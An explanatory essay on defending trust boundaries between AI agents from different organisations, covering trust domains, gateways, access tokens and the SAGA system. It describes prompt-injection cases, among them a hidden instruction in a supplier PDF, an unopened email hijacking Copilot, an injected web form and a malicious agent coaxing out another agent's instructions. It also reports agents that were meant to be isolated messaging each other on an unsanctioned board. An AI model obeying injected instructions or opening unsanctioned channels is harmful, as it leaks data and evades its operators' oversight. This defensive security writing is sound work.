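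The contractor's agent is difficult because authority over it is divided. The manufacturer can shut it down and read its logs, but the contractor decides what it tries to do. It fails Li and Xia's test because the manufacturer can't rewrite the agent's instructions on its own. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-207*, a compliance catalogue, NIST's zero trust guidance has a separate scenario for contractors and other non-employees, who need limited access to particular resources. The manufacturer could similarly set up a separate SPIFFE domain for guests, with its own root, so that the contractor's certificate would show that the agent was a guest.

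Whether the vendor's agent is external is more contentious. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, say that when a vendor runs an agent or its model, the vendor and the customer are "jointly deploying one agent". This is surely right for the purchasing agent, which doesn't become external just because a cloud company runs its language model. It also seems right for a hired agent whose goals and permissions the manufacturer sets. But in the accounting example the vendor sets them and could change them overnight, so it is safer to treat that agent as external. The same product could fall inside the trust domain if the vendor gave its customers control of the agent's instructions, credentials and logs.

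The vendor and the manufacturer can still recognise each other's programs. A hosted product can fetch a customer's public keys through SPIFFE and use them to check that a caller belongs to that customer. Each company keeps its own root, so the two domains stay separate.

The operator risks confusing the personal agent with its owner. The buyer is a trusted member of staff, but the manufacturer doesn't govern the buyer's agent. Reid and colleagues point out that people who run their own agents can approve their own use, without the risk and compliance reviews that a company would require. The table puts this agent outside four of the five edges. If it signs in with the buyer's password, however, the operator will mistake it for the buyer if it checks only the login. An operator can make the same mistake with people outside the company. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may classify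 a system as entirely its own because it expects a human customer or supplier at the other end, when that person is using an agent.

Drawing the edge by ownership would count the subsidiary's agent as internal, which is wrong because the subsidiary's security team makes its own rules. Li and Xia allow a separately governed unit inside an organisation to be its own domain. If the parent's security team could overrule the subsidiary's, the agent would be internal and the other four edges would need to be re-examined.

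Sharing a model doesn't bring two companies' agents under shared governance, so none of these edges puts them in the same trust domain for that reason, and the operator shouldn't either. But a shared model may give the agents the same weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options and random choice among them, the figure would be about 33%. Two agents on one model would presumably agree even more often. The purchasing agent may therefore miss an error in the sales agent's offer for the same reason that the sales agent made it.

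### Why membership should not confer trust

All five edges correctly place the misled purchasing agent inside the domain, because the manufacturer still governs it and can stop it or correct its instructions. But if the payroll agent obeys every internal agent, the hostile offer can reach the salaries through the purchasing agent. King and colleagues therefore say that membership does not imply universal trust among agents, and they require a decision under the domain's policy for each interaction.

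AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends dividing agents among trust zones that reflect actual risk: public, internal operational and privileged. The manufacturer could put an agent that answers unknown suppliers in the public zone, its purchasing and stock agents in the internal operational zone, and its payroll agent in the privileged zone. An agent must pass an authorisation check before it can directly instruct an agent in a more trusted zone.

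AWS warns particularly against a flat network, in which every agent can contact every other, because one compromised agent then has a direct path to all the rest. A company can carefully secure the agents that deal with outsiders and still end up with a flat network if it treats everything behind those agents as trusted. Dividing the network into zones isn't enough on its own. If a payroll agent, for example, obeys any caller that can reach it, an attacker needs only one open connection to give it instructions. AWS therefore recommends both network rules that limit which zones can connect and, for each agent, a list of the callers that may give it instructions. The agent must also verify those callers' identities.

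AWS's own access tool counts everyone in the chosen account or organisation as trusted, but only to decide which access to report as external, so it does not conflict with this advice. A company that took "trusted" in that report to mean "permitted to give instructions" would be building the flat network that AWS warns against.

AWS sells the products that it recommends for this purpose and gives no test results for the zones. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because agents in experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues installed malware when another agent asked them to. But zones can't prevent misuse of a connection that the operator has allowed. Suppose the purchasing agent may ask the payroll agent who in the purchasing department is on leave. A hostile offer can also make the purchasing agent ask that question, and the payroll agent will receive a permitted request from a familiar caller.

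Internal agents also pass on ordinary mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe Barrak's study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A bad plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The stock agent should therefore check an order for 40,000 bearings against what the warehouse can hold, even though it came from the purchasing agent and no attacker was involved.

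### One large domain or many small ones

An operator could also limit damage by splitting its agents among several domains, each with its own policy and signing keys. Someone who steals one domain's signing key can invent identities only in that domain. SPIFFE allows a domain to represent a person, an organisation, a department or an environment, such as testing. It generally advises separate domains for programs that run in different physical locations or under different security practices.

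The disadvantage is that more contacts now cross an edge, and each needs an approval under default refusal. Suppose an operator divides *n* agents equally among *k* domains, and agents in the same domain can contact one another freely. A misled agent can then reach *n*/*k* − 1 others without an approval. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of domains, and each pair may need its own approval. The figures for 12 agents are as follows.

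| Number of domains | Other agents a misled agent can reach freely | Pairs of domains that may need approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 15 |
| 12 | 0 | 66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. Going from one domain to three means that eight agents can no longer be reached without approval, and it creates three pairs of domains. Going from three to twelve protects only three more agents and creates another 63 pairs. A real operator would need fewer approvals because many pairs have no reason to talk, but some pairs would need two, one for each direction. The people who give approvals may also start to approve requests without reading them.

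Separate domains also mean more approvals for outside partners. If the purchasing and stock agents share a domain, one approval can let a haulage firm's agent ask the purchasing agent about an order and the stock agent about a collection time. If each has its own domain, the firm needs two approvals, perhaps from managers who disagree about whether to trust it.

Trust zones inside one large domain avoid some of this work. A single authority governs all the zones, so it can write one rule that lets the purchasing agent ask the stock agent for warehouse levels, and nobody has to approve each new case. But the same authority can weaken the rule by mistake, and one stolen root key would compromise every zone. AWS recommends automated checks that raise an alarm when someone opens an unauthorised connection between zones.

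A separate domain is probably worth the extra approvals when a different person is responsible for its agents, or when its security practices are much stricter or looser than those of neighboring domains. The manufacturer's payroll agent would qualify if the head of human resources is responsible for salary data and can refuse requests from the rest of the company. The purchasing and stock agents could share a domain, because they exchange messages all day and the same manager would have to approve both sides if they were in separate domains.

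## What counts as interaction

Suppose the manufacturer classes the bearing supplier's sales agent as external and has not approved it. The purchasing agent's A2A endpoint, where it receives requests from other agents, refuses the sales agent's messages. The sales agent then emails its offer as a PDF, which the purchasing agent opens because it reads the department's incoming quotations. Whether the manufacturer's rule has failed depends on what it forbids, and it could be read in three ways, from narrow to wide.

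- Under the message definition, an external agent interacts with an internal one only when the two exchange messages directly.
- Under the channel definition, it interacts whenever its output reaches an internal agent, by any route.
- Under the influence definition, it interacts whenever its actions make any difference to what an internal agent does.

The PDF does not count as interaction under the message definition. It breaches the rule under the channel definition, and also under the influence definition if it changes anything the purchasing agent does.

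### Why direct messages are too narrow

Defining interaction as an exchange of messages makes it easy to enforce rules on it. In the A2A Project's specification, content travels as messages and artifacts that arrive at a known address, where the manufacturer could refuse or log every interaction.

But a language model receives much the same text however the offer arrives. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection and data leaks, writes this as z = concat(I_T, O_U). Here z is the combined text the model works from, I_T is the trusted instructions, and O_U is everything from untrusted sources, including documents, comments, web text and tool outputs.

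In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) objects to security policies that describe a mechanism, because it is easy to satisfy the letter of such a policy while defeating its purpose. For example, an endpoint rule might stop the sales agent's message but let through the same words in an attachment.

The message definition can even miss an agent at the other end of a connection. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a developer can offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool. The purchasing agent might therefore call what looks like a price-lookup tool while the supplier's agent writes the answers. The foundation holds that the boundary between the two protocols depends on the interaction, not on the code behind the endpoint. That is sensible advice for choosing a protocol, but an operator that wants to keep external agents out has to ask who runs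 that code.

### Why any influence is too wide

The influence definition has a precise form, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced as noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if the second group always sees the same outputs as it would if the first group had done nothing. Rushby states the test with a function that deletes, or "purges", the first group's actions from the record:

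output after w = output after purge(w)

The equation must hold for every sequence w of actions, whoever takes them. For default refusal, the first group is the unapproved external agents and the second is the operator's internal agents.

Suppose that on Monday the buyer asks for 4,000 bearings, the sales agent posts a price of €1.80 on the supplier's website, and the stock agent reports that 500 bearings are left. The purged sequence contains only the buyer's request and the stock report. If the purchasing agent orders from this supplier in the full sequence but from its usual source in the purged one, the sales agent has interfered, even though nobody did anything improper.

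Rushby's version assumes a machine whose inputs fully determine its outputs. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) handles this by giving both runs the same random starting state. The manufacturer could do the same in a test, but it could not check the equation from a live system's logs, because they would record only one of the two runs.

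The definition of noninterference isn't tied to particular routes such as endpoints, emails or files, so it also covers routes that nobody has thought of. However, an agent that reads the open web cannot satisfy it. The purchasing agent would have to behave the same way whatever appeared on any page that an unapproved agent might have written. The manufacturer seldom knows who wrote a page, so this means almost every page. The purchasing agent could comply only by ignoring what it read, which would make reading pointless. Dongol rejects noninterference for agents on similar grounds, since a useful agent lets untrusted content affect what it does.

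Giving up the web would not be enough either. Suppose a rival's agent buys all of an approved distributor's bearings. The distributor reports that it has sold out, so the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders elsewhere. The rival's agent has changed the order without sending the manufacturer anything. Even a refused message would count as interaction if handling it delayed other work long enough to alter a reply. Nobody could sensibly approve or refuse such influences one at a time. *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, calls the definition elegant but warns that it may be hard to apply to real systems.

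### Channels the operator can list

The channel definition covers the PDF, support tickets, shared documents, chat rooms, a meeting bot's notes, and replies from a tool that is itself an agent. It excludes the rival's purchase because the sold-out notice comes from the distributor, not the rival.

This definition is workable because the manufacturer can list the places each internal agent takes text from, then close, approve or limit each one. Reading the web still counts as interaction, but the manufacturer doesn't have to ban it. It could, for instance, approve certain sites or give web access only to an agent that can't place orders.

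Rushby calls such a policy channel control and gives it a formal basis. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address goes through a separate bypass so that the network can read it. The input influences the output, so noninterference fails. The policy instead requires all influence to pass through one of those two components. Similarly, the manufacturer could allow outside text to affect the purchasing agent only through a component it has chosen for the purpose, such as a mail screen. Rushby treats specifying what the components must do as a separate problem, so a screen that passes everything would satisfy the policy.

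One difficulty in applying the channel definition is that the manufacturer often can't tell who wrote a text. An email from the supplier might come from a salesman, the supplier's AI sales agent, or a salesman who pasted in the agent's draft. The safest course is to apply the rule to the channel and treat any unapproved text from outside as possibly written by an external agent. The drawback is that this delays some messages written by people.

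People also pass things on. If the buyer pastes the PDF's text into a chat with the purchasing agent, the sales agent's output has reached that agent. If the buyer reads the PDF and types €1.80 into a price field, the sales agent has influenced the order, but its text hasn't reached the purchasing agent. It seems reasonable to count only the first case as interaction, because a number in a price field can be wrong but can hardly carry an instruction.

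The table applies the three definitions to these cases and assumes that each event changes what the purchasing agent does.

| Event | Message definition | Channel definition | Influence definition | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The endpoint accepts the sales agent's message | Interaction | Interaction | Interaction | Endpoint rule |
| The purchasing agent reads the emailed PDF | None | Interaction | Interaction | Mail rule |
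| The supplier's agent answers as an MCP tool | None | Interaction | Interaction | List of approved tools |
| The buyer types the PDF's price into a form | None | None | Interaction | The buyer's judgement |
| A rival's agent buys the distributor's stock | None | None | Interaction | None |

The manufacturer's list of channels may also be incomplete. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Those agents all worked for one company, so the failure was in keeping its own agents separate, but it is still a good reason to check any declared isolation. The manufacturer could send a harmless, unusual phrase through its mail, web forms and shared folders, then search its agents' logs for it. Finding the phrase would reveal an open channel,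 though finding nothing would not prove that every channel was closed.

### Four controls on one PDF

The PDF might contain a hidden instruction for the purchasing agent to send the supplier its competitors' bids. The manufacturer can intervene at several points, and the controls fail in different ways.

The endpoint rule has already worked. It refused the sales agent's message, and it has no bearing on email.

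A mail rule could hold attachments from unapproved senders until a person has looked at them. The rule acts before the model reads anything, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. But it has to cover everything that feeds the agent, not only the messages that someone opens. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot took in hidden instructions from an email that its recipient had never opened, because it gathered mail and company files by itself. Microsoft has since deployed a fix. A mail rule would not have stopped an attack using a flaw that Noma Security found in Salesforce's agents, because the instructions arrived through a web form for sales enquiries and took effect when an employee later asked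 about the enquiry.

A less restrictive control is marking, where the software labels the PDF's text as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The purchasing agent can still use the offer. But Dongol cites work by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences, including one that marks untrusted text.

Labels are more useful when software outside the model enforces them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes systems that label data by its origin and use the labels to block data from sensitive operations. The purchasing agent could then summarise the PDF, but the software would block payments to a bank account whose number came from it. One such system, FIDES, has a noninterference theorem, but only for a single fixed way of running an agent. Garby cautions that these systems often relax their guarantees by design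 to stay usable, and that reviewers should scrutinise the exceptions. The manufacturer would need at least one exception, so that the price in an offer could be used in an order.

With outbound limits, the manufacturer assumes that the model may obey the hidden line and restricts what it can do next. Dongol proves a result about one such limit, in which a monitor outside the model withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The standard of success is weaker than noninterference. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text, and counts a disclosure as a leak only if the imaginary agent would never make it. If the purchasing agent tells any supplier the warehouse's opening hours on request, then tricking it into revealing them doesn't count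 as a leak, but tricking it into revealing a competitor's bid does.

When the purchasing agent's own plan triggers the withdrawal of its ability to send messages, the withdrawal has to come before the agent opens the PDF. If the agent opens the PDF and looks up the competing bids first, the hidden line can make it send them out before it gives up the ability. Giving up the ability between opening the PDF and looking up the bids protects the bids, but not whatever the agent remembers from earlier work.

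Dongol's proof assumes that trusted software fixes the agent's plan in advance, that each injected instruction triggers a single call, and that the model obeys on a schedule that doesn't depend on what it finds. It covers attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. It applies only to leaks in single-agent systems, so it doesn't cover a PDF that tricks an agent into ordering 40,000 bearings. The purchasing agent also could no longer answer the supplier. A person or a separate program would have to send the reply, without including anything the purchasing agent had written.

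For an unapproved supplier, the mail rule comes closest to default refusal because it keeps the supplier's text from reaching the model. Outbound limits are also useful, since the purchasing agent must read some outside text and even approved suppliers can send hostile files. Marking takes little effort, but the manufacturer shouldn't rely on it alone.

### When the internal agent makes the call

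So far the sales agent has initiated contact, but the purchasing agent might instead call the sales agent and ask for a price. A rule that blocked only incoming requests would permit this call, but the reply is still an external agent's output.

The exposure can begin before the call if the purchasing agent reads a poisoned agent card while looking for suppliers. The A2A Project warns developers to treat everything from an external agent as untrusted input, including its card, messages, artifacts and task statuses.

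A single call can also open a long conversation. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant and had it ask a malicious outside research assistant for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions and its user's earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer. In another test, the financial assistant bought ten shares that its user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

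A company that sells protection against such attacks ran these demonstrations, and Unit 42 had not seen the technique in real use. Still, they show that the agent that starts a conversation can lose control of it.

For long tasks, A2A also lets the caller supply a web address to which the called agent can later send updates. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's current version, still lists this feature. A manufacturer that allows outgoing calls and uses the feature therefore also opens an incoming route.

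Outgoing calls can arguably be treated more leniently, because the manufacturer chooses whom its agents call and a stranger can't make thousands of attempts on its own initiative. This argument is persuasive if the purchasing agent calls only named suppliers, but much weaker if the agent searches a public catalogue and picks whichever card looks best, because strangers can then write cards in order to be picked. Calls also reveal information. For example, a supplier that receives a request for 4,000 bearings by Friday learns that the manufacturer is in a hurry. An approval should therefore state who may start contact and cover the replies and later updates as well as the opening request.

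### Who receives the answer

Even if an operator checks every incoming request, an external agent can still receive information by being present when someone else asks a question. Kolhe's article for the Cloud Security Alliance takes an example from the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it works with the officer's permissions. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's pay budget. The agent retrieves salary files that the officer is allowed to see and posts an answer that shows the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel.

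Kolhe proposes that the software first work out who will see an answer, then retrieve only data that all of them may see. If P(i) is the set of data that person or agent i may see, answers in a channel with n members may draw only on P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n). Suppose the manufacturer shares a chat room with the bearing supplier, whose sales agent it has by now approved for questions about delivery dates. The buyer may see delivery dates, stock levels and competing bids, but the sales agent may see only delivery dates. If the buyer asks the purchasing agent in that room for the lowest competing bid, the purchasing agent should not answer there, but it could answer in a private chat with the buyer.

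Kolhe works at Okta, which sells this kind of software, and gives no test results. The article also claims that four serious flaws from 2025 all arose because the software checked who could retrieve data but not who would receive it. That explanation fits three of them. In the fourth, ServiceNow's platform failed to check who was asking, so an attacker who knew someone's email address could pose as that person.

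In those three cases, the data went to a web address that the attacker controlled, which a list of the people in a chat room would not have included. The address in the Salesforce attack was still on the list of permitted destinations after its registration had lapsed, and it cost $5 to buy. In a flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector, the data leaked through a link that Slack itself fetched to show a preview. The manufacturer should therefore count as a recipient any address to which its agents, or the programs that display their messages, can send data.

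## How the boundary is enforced: identity, gateways and access tokens

When a message reaches the manufacturer under the name of the bearing supplier's sales agent, software has to check the name, look for an approval that covers the contact, and block the message if there is none. One way is to use a gateway, a component at the edge of a trust domain that checks every message crossing it. Another is to use access tokens, short-lived credentials that let one named agent make a limited number of requests to another. Both depend on reliable identification, because an allowlist is useless if anyone can claim a name on it.

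### How an agent proves whose it is

An agent's credential, such as a SPIFFE certificate, contains its identifier and a public key, and the agent keeps the matching key secret. King and colleagues require every credential to expire and recommend lifetimes of hours or days. They also recommend that the identifier stay the same when the keys change, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to approve the sales agent again each time the supplier replaces a key.

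A credential alone proves little, because anyone who has received it can copy it. King and colleagues therefore require proof of possession, in which the agent shows that it holds the secret key. For example, the manufacturer's gateway can send the caller a fresh random number to sign with that key, then check the signature against the public key in the credential. An impostor with only a copy of the credential can't produce the signature, and replaying an earlier answer fails because the number has changed.

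The sales agent needs the same assurance about the manufacturer, so King and colleagues require mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity before exchanging anything sensitive. Agents can do this with mutual TLS, which uses the same encryption as web traffic but requires both ends to present certificates. Mutual TLS also protects the purchasing agent when it places the call, since a fake supplier at a forged address would not have the real supplier's key. If a gateway is between the two agents, each authenticates the gateway, and the purchasing agent relies on the gateway to identify the caller.

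The credential must also keep the agent's identity separate from that of its principal. The sales agent might be acting for an account manager who can quote prices but can't change the supplier's bank details. If the manufacturer can see both identities, it can accept a quotation from this pair and reject a new bank account number. Separate identities also help prevent the confused-deputy problem, in which someone uses an agent that has wide permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the caller a server authenticates may be a coordinating service acting for an end user. A server that checks only the coordinating service can't tell its end users apart.

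### What A2A leaves to the operator

A2A requires less than King and colleagues do. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary of version 1.0, quotes a requirement to use encrypted web connections in production. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that clients check the server's certificate. The server can choose among several established methods of identifying callers, including API keys, the OAuth 2.0 login standard and mutual TLS.

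These methods differ greatly in strength. An API key is a long password that the caller sends with its requests, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. A manufacturer could give its suppliers API keys and comply with A2A without requiring proof of possession.

According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 added support for mutual TLS and a way to verify signatures on agent cards, and it removed two outdated OAuth login procedures. Card signatures remain optional. AGNTCY identifies two things that an operator still has to find elsewhere: an identity for the agent that others can verify cryptographically, and permissions tied to a task instead of to the agent as a whole. The gap is real, though AGNTCY has an interest in pointing it out because it builds software for the first of these.

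Operators may not need a new protocol to fill this gap. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes combining OAuth with existing standards for identifying programs. It is another Internet-Draft, and a copy from the IETF (2026), the internet standards body, shows that it was still under revision in July. Until such a combination is settled, an operator that refuses external agents by default should set its own minimum requirement, such as mutual TLS for every approved agent.

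### BodySnatcher: a name accepted as proof

The flaw described in Kolhe's article, which let an attacker pose as someone else, was in ServiceNow software that companies use to handle internal requests. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw and named it BodySnatcher, says it arose because the software both contained a secret that was the same across the whole platform and linked callers to user accounts by email address.

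A secret shared across a platform shows at most that the caller knows it, and people give their email addresses to strangers, so neither could establish who was calling. Together they let an attacker direct AI agents in another person's name without going through the company's usual login checks. Knowles (2026) reports in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* that the attacker could start with no credentials and create hidden accounts for later use.

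The attacker could have bypassed an allowlist by choosing the name of someone already on it. Giving each caller a separate key and requiring proof of possession would have addressed the problem. Limiting the agents' own powers would have reduced the damage. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a copy of the public vulnerability record, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), published on 12 January, lists two ServiceNow products affected by the flaw. ServiceNow has released corrected versions, and GCVE's copy of the record lists the exploitation status as "none". BodySnatcher is therefore evidence of a serious design error, but not of an actual theft.

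### A gateway between two domains

Suppose the supplier's sales agent wants to ask the manufacturer's purchasing agent about a delivery date. Even if the sales agent is well authenticated, its token comes from the supplier's domain, and the manufacturer's agents have no reason to accept it. King and colleagues therefore have the gateway obtain a new token for the manufacturer's domain, in a sequence they label F1 to F6.

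1. F1: The sales agent gives the gateway its token from the supplier's domain and states what it intends to do.
2. F2: The gateway checks the request against policy and asks an authorisation server to exchange the token. An existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, covers this step.
3. F3: The server issues a token that is valid in the manufacturer's domain and permits only what the task needs.
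4. F4: The request goes to the purchasing agent with the new token and a signed account of the task and of who is behind it.
5. F5: The gateway and the receiving side check that nobody has revoked the credentials.
6. F6: The systems involved write audit records.

Default refusal would take effect at F2. If no approval covers the sales agent, the server doesn't exchange the agent's token, and the purchasing agent rejects any request without a valid one. King and colleagues separate the component that intercepts a request from the one that decides on it, so the manufacturer could keep its approvals in one place and have several gateways enforce them.

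The diagram of the six steps doesn't assign the authorisation server to either domain, but in an example in the draft's appendix, the destination domain issues the new token. Refusing external agents by default requires this arrangement, because if the manufacturer's agents accepted tokens issued by the supplier's server, the supplier could admit its own agents.

The account that travels with the request at F4 lists the person or service that began the task and each agent that has handled it since. It also gives the purpose of the task and how many more times an agent may pass it on. If the sales agent forwards a request from a haulage firm's agent, the purchasing agent's side can see where the request came from and apply a rule to the whole chain. King and colleagues require a signature at each link so that an agent in the middle can't remove the agent before it from the account.

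The audit record at F6 must include the time, the identities of the agent and its principal, the chain, the resource, the decision and the policy behind it. In the appendix's example, both domains link their records to the same workflow. Linking the records would help with the untraceable trade that Ko and colleagues imagine, although the companies would still have to show each other their logs.

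A gateway can enforce policy only on traffic that passes through it, so an emailed PDF needs a separate control. Someone who took over the gateway could admit anyone. The gateway also becomes more sensitive if the operator has it decrypt messages for inspection, which King and colleagues allow if both domains consent. A message with a valid token can still be harmful, and F1 to F6 include no step that checks the text for injected instructions. The draft sets out requirements but doesn't include a test of a working system.

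### How SAGA admits an agent

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that uses access tokens to enforce contact rules. The paper has since appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. The system is designed for agents that run on people's own devices. Its "users" own the agents and set their rules, so they act as operators.

A central service called the Provider keeps a registry of owners and agents. To register, an owner chooses an email address as an identifier, obtains a certificate for a signing key and sets a passphrase. An outside identity service confirms that the owner is a real person. Only registered people can add agents, so an agent can't enrol another agent by itself.

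The owner then registers each agent with its address, its certificate and a long-term pair of public and secret access keys. The owner also makes a batch of one-time key pairs and signs each public key. The Provider receives the public keys, and the agent keeps the secret ones. The Provider checks the signatures and confirms that the agent's name is unique, then signs the registration. The agent can show that signature to others.

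Registration also includes a contact policy, a list of rules that set which agents may start contact and how many one-time keys each may receive. An agent that matches no rule gets no key and can't start contact. The policy therefore works as an allowlist, although a rule counts as an approval only if someone with authority wrote it.

If the manufacturer and the bearing supplier both used SAGA, the sales agent would reach the purchasing agent as follows.

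1. The sales agent asks the Provider for access to the purchasing agent. The Provider checks the contact policy and the number of keys remaining for this caller. If both allow it, the Provider hands over the purchasing agent's address and a single one-time public key, and lowers the count by one.
2. The sales agent checks the signatures on what it has received. It opens a mutually authenticated connection to the purchasing agent and presents the one-time key with its own signed registration.
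3. The software on both sides computes a shared key that nobody else can compute.
4. The purchasing agent's software creates a token with a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the sales agent's public access key. It encrypts the token with the shared key and sends it.
5. The sales agent attaches the token to each request. The purchasing agent's software checks that it issued the token to this caller, that the token hasn't expired and that requests remain.

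The two agents then communicate directly, and the sales agent returns to the Provider only when it needs another token. Software around the language model does all the checking, so a persuasive message can't get an expired token accepted.

The two agents compute the shared key using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both agents use the same prime number p and base g. The sales agent has a long-term secret x and publishes g^x mod p, the remainder when g^x is divided by p. The purchasing agent has a one-time secret y and publishes g^y mod p. Each agent raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(xy) mod p.

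For example, let p = 23, g = 5, x = 6 and y = 15. The sales agent publishes 5^6 mod 23 = 8, and the purchasing agent publishes 5^15 mod 23 = 19. The sales agent then computes 19^6 mod 23, the purchasing agent computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 could find the secrets by trial and error. SAGA uses a version based on elliptic curves and 256-bit keys, for which no practical method of finding the secrets is known.

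### What a contact budget limits

The sample policy in SAGA has four rules. An asterisk stands for any name.

| Agents that match | Keys for each calling agent |
|---|---|
| alice@company.com:calendar_agent | 15 |
| *@company.com:calendar_agent | 10 |
| *@company.com:* | 25 |
| bob@mail.com:* | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the top three rules. The Provider applies the most specific one, so the agent can receive 15 keys instead of the 25 allowed by the general rule for her company. Each key yields one token. If each token allows, say, 20 requests, the agent can make at most 15 × 20 = 300 requests before the owner raises its budget or resets the count. It may make fewer, because a token can expire before all its requests are used.

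The budget applies to each calling agent separately, so the rule for company.com doesn't cap the company's total keys or requests. If the company has 40 agents that aren't calendar agents, together they can receive 40 × 25 = 1,000 keys and make 20,000 requests. The company can also register more agents, each of which can receive another 25 keys. Bob could multiply his budget of 100 in the same way, because his rule covers every agent he owns.

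The total supply of one-time keys sets another limit. If the owner has uploaded only 200, all callers together can receive at most 200 tokens and make at most 4,000 requests. But the 40 agents could use up all the keys before Bob's agent asks for one. The limit also disappears if the owner's software uploads new keys whenever the supply runs low. To limit a supplier as a whole, an operator could list the supplier's agents by name or add a shared budget for the company, which SAGA doesn't have.

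### Compromised agents, copies and shared keys

Syros and colleagues consider five abilities of an attacker. The attacker might register malicious agents, take over a legitimate one, or create agents under many identities. An agent might also make unregistered copies of itself or give its keys and tokens to another agent.

SAGA limits what a compromised agent can do but does not detect the compromise. If someone hijacks the supplier's sales agent, they can use its current tokens and request more, one key at a time, from every agent that has admitted it. The hijacker can continue until the tokens and budgets run out or an owner notices and blocks the sales agent.

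Similarly, an unregistered copy of the sales agent can't get its own registration, but it can use the original's name and keys. The purchasing agent can't tell the two apart, because proof of possession shows only that a caller holds the right key. Copying doesn't increase the budget, so if the sales agent is allowed 300 requests, it shares those 300 with all its copies.

Shared keys raise the same difficulty. A stolen token is useless by itself, because the software compares the access key named in the token with the caller's. If the sales agent also hands over its secret keys, the recipient can do everything the sales agent can. King and colleagues recommend keeping secret keys in protected hardware, where available, to make them harder to copy, but hardware can't stop a dishonest agent from relaying another agent's requests under its own name.

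SAGA's defence against false identities is less convincing. Syros and colleagues argue that SAGA prevents such attacks because every agent must have a unique, registered identifier, but one person can still register 40 agents under 40 different names. Linking each agent to a verified human makes this easier to trace and lets an owner write a rule about that person. It doesn't stop the person from getting extra budgets under a wildcard rule.

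The researchers also implemented eight attacks. SAGA stopped seven, including connections without a certificate, expired or stolen tokens, and requests from agents outside the contact policy. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token ran out, as designed. These tests confirm that the software follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence about attacks that the designers did not anticipate.

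Request limits may also come too late to prevent harm. In a conversation from a later paper on SAGA by Laws and colleagues, a malicious agent asks another person's agent for his travel expenses, email address and bank account number "for reimbursement", and the other agent supplies all of them in its first reply. A cap of 300 requests protects against flooding and slow, repeated probing, but it still allows 300 attempts at an attack that needs only one successful request.

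### The time that SAGA adds

The cost of SAGA in time is small. Registering an agent took the Provider about 213 milliseconds, and this happens once. Checking a token took each side about a quarter of a millisecond. Most of the recurring delay comes from returning to the Provider for a new key. Syros and colleagues model the total for m requests as

total delay = (R + t) × (m / Q, rounded up)

where R is the time for a message to travel to the Provider and back, t is the time for cryptography, which they measured at 7 milliseconds, and Q is the number of requests per token. If R is 150 milliseconds, 100 requests with a limit of 20 per token need five trips and take 5 × 157 = 785 milliseconds in total. With one request per token, the delay would be 15.7 seconds. A small limit gives a hijacked agent less time between checks, at the price of more trips to the Provider.

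Syros and colleagues also gave pairs of agents three tasks, with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast. Each token allowed ten requests.

| Task | Model | Model and network time | Time added by SAGA | SAGA's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Submit an expense report | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
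| Write a blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

The agents completed all three tasks. The success criteria were fairly strict for the meeting, which had to appear in both calendars without a conflict, but the blog post only had to exist under the right file name. All the agents had permission to talk to each other, so the tests measured the overhead of checking a permitted contact but not the work lost when a policy blocks a useful one.

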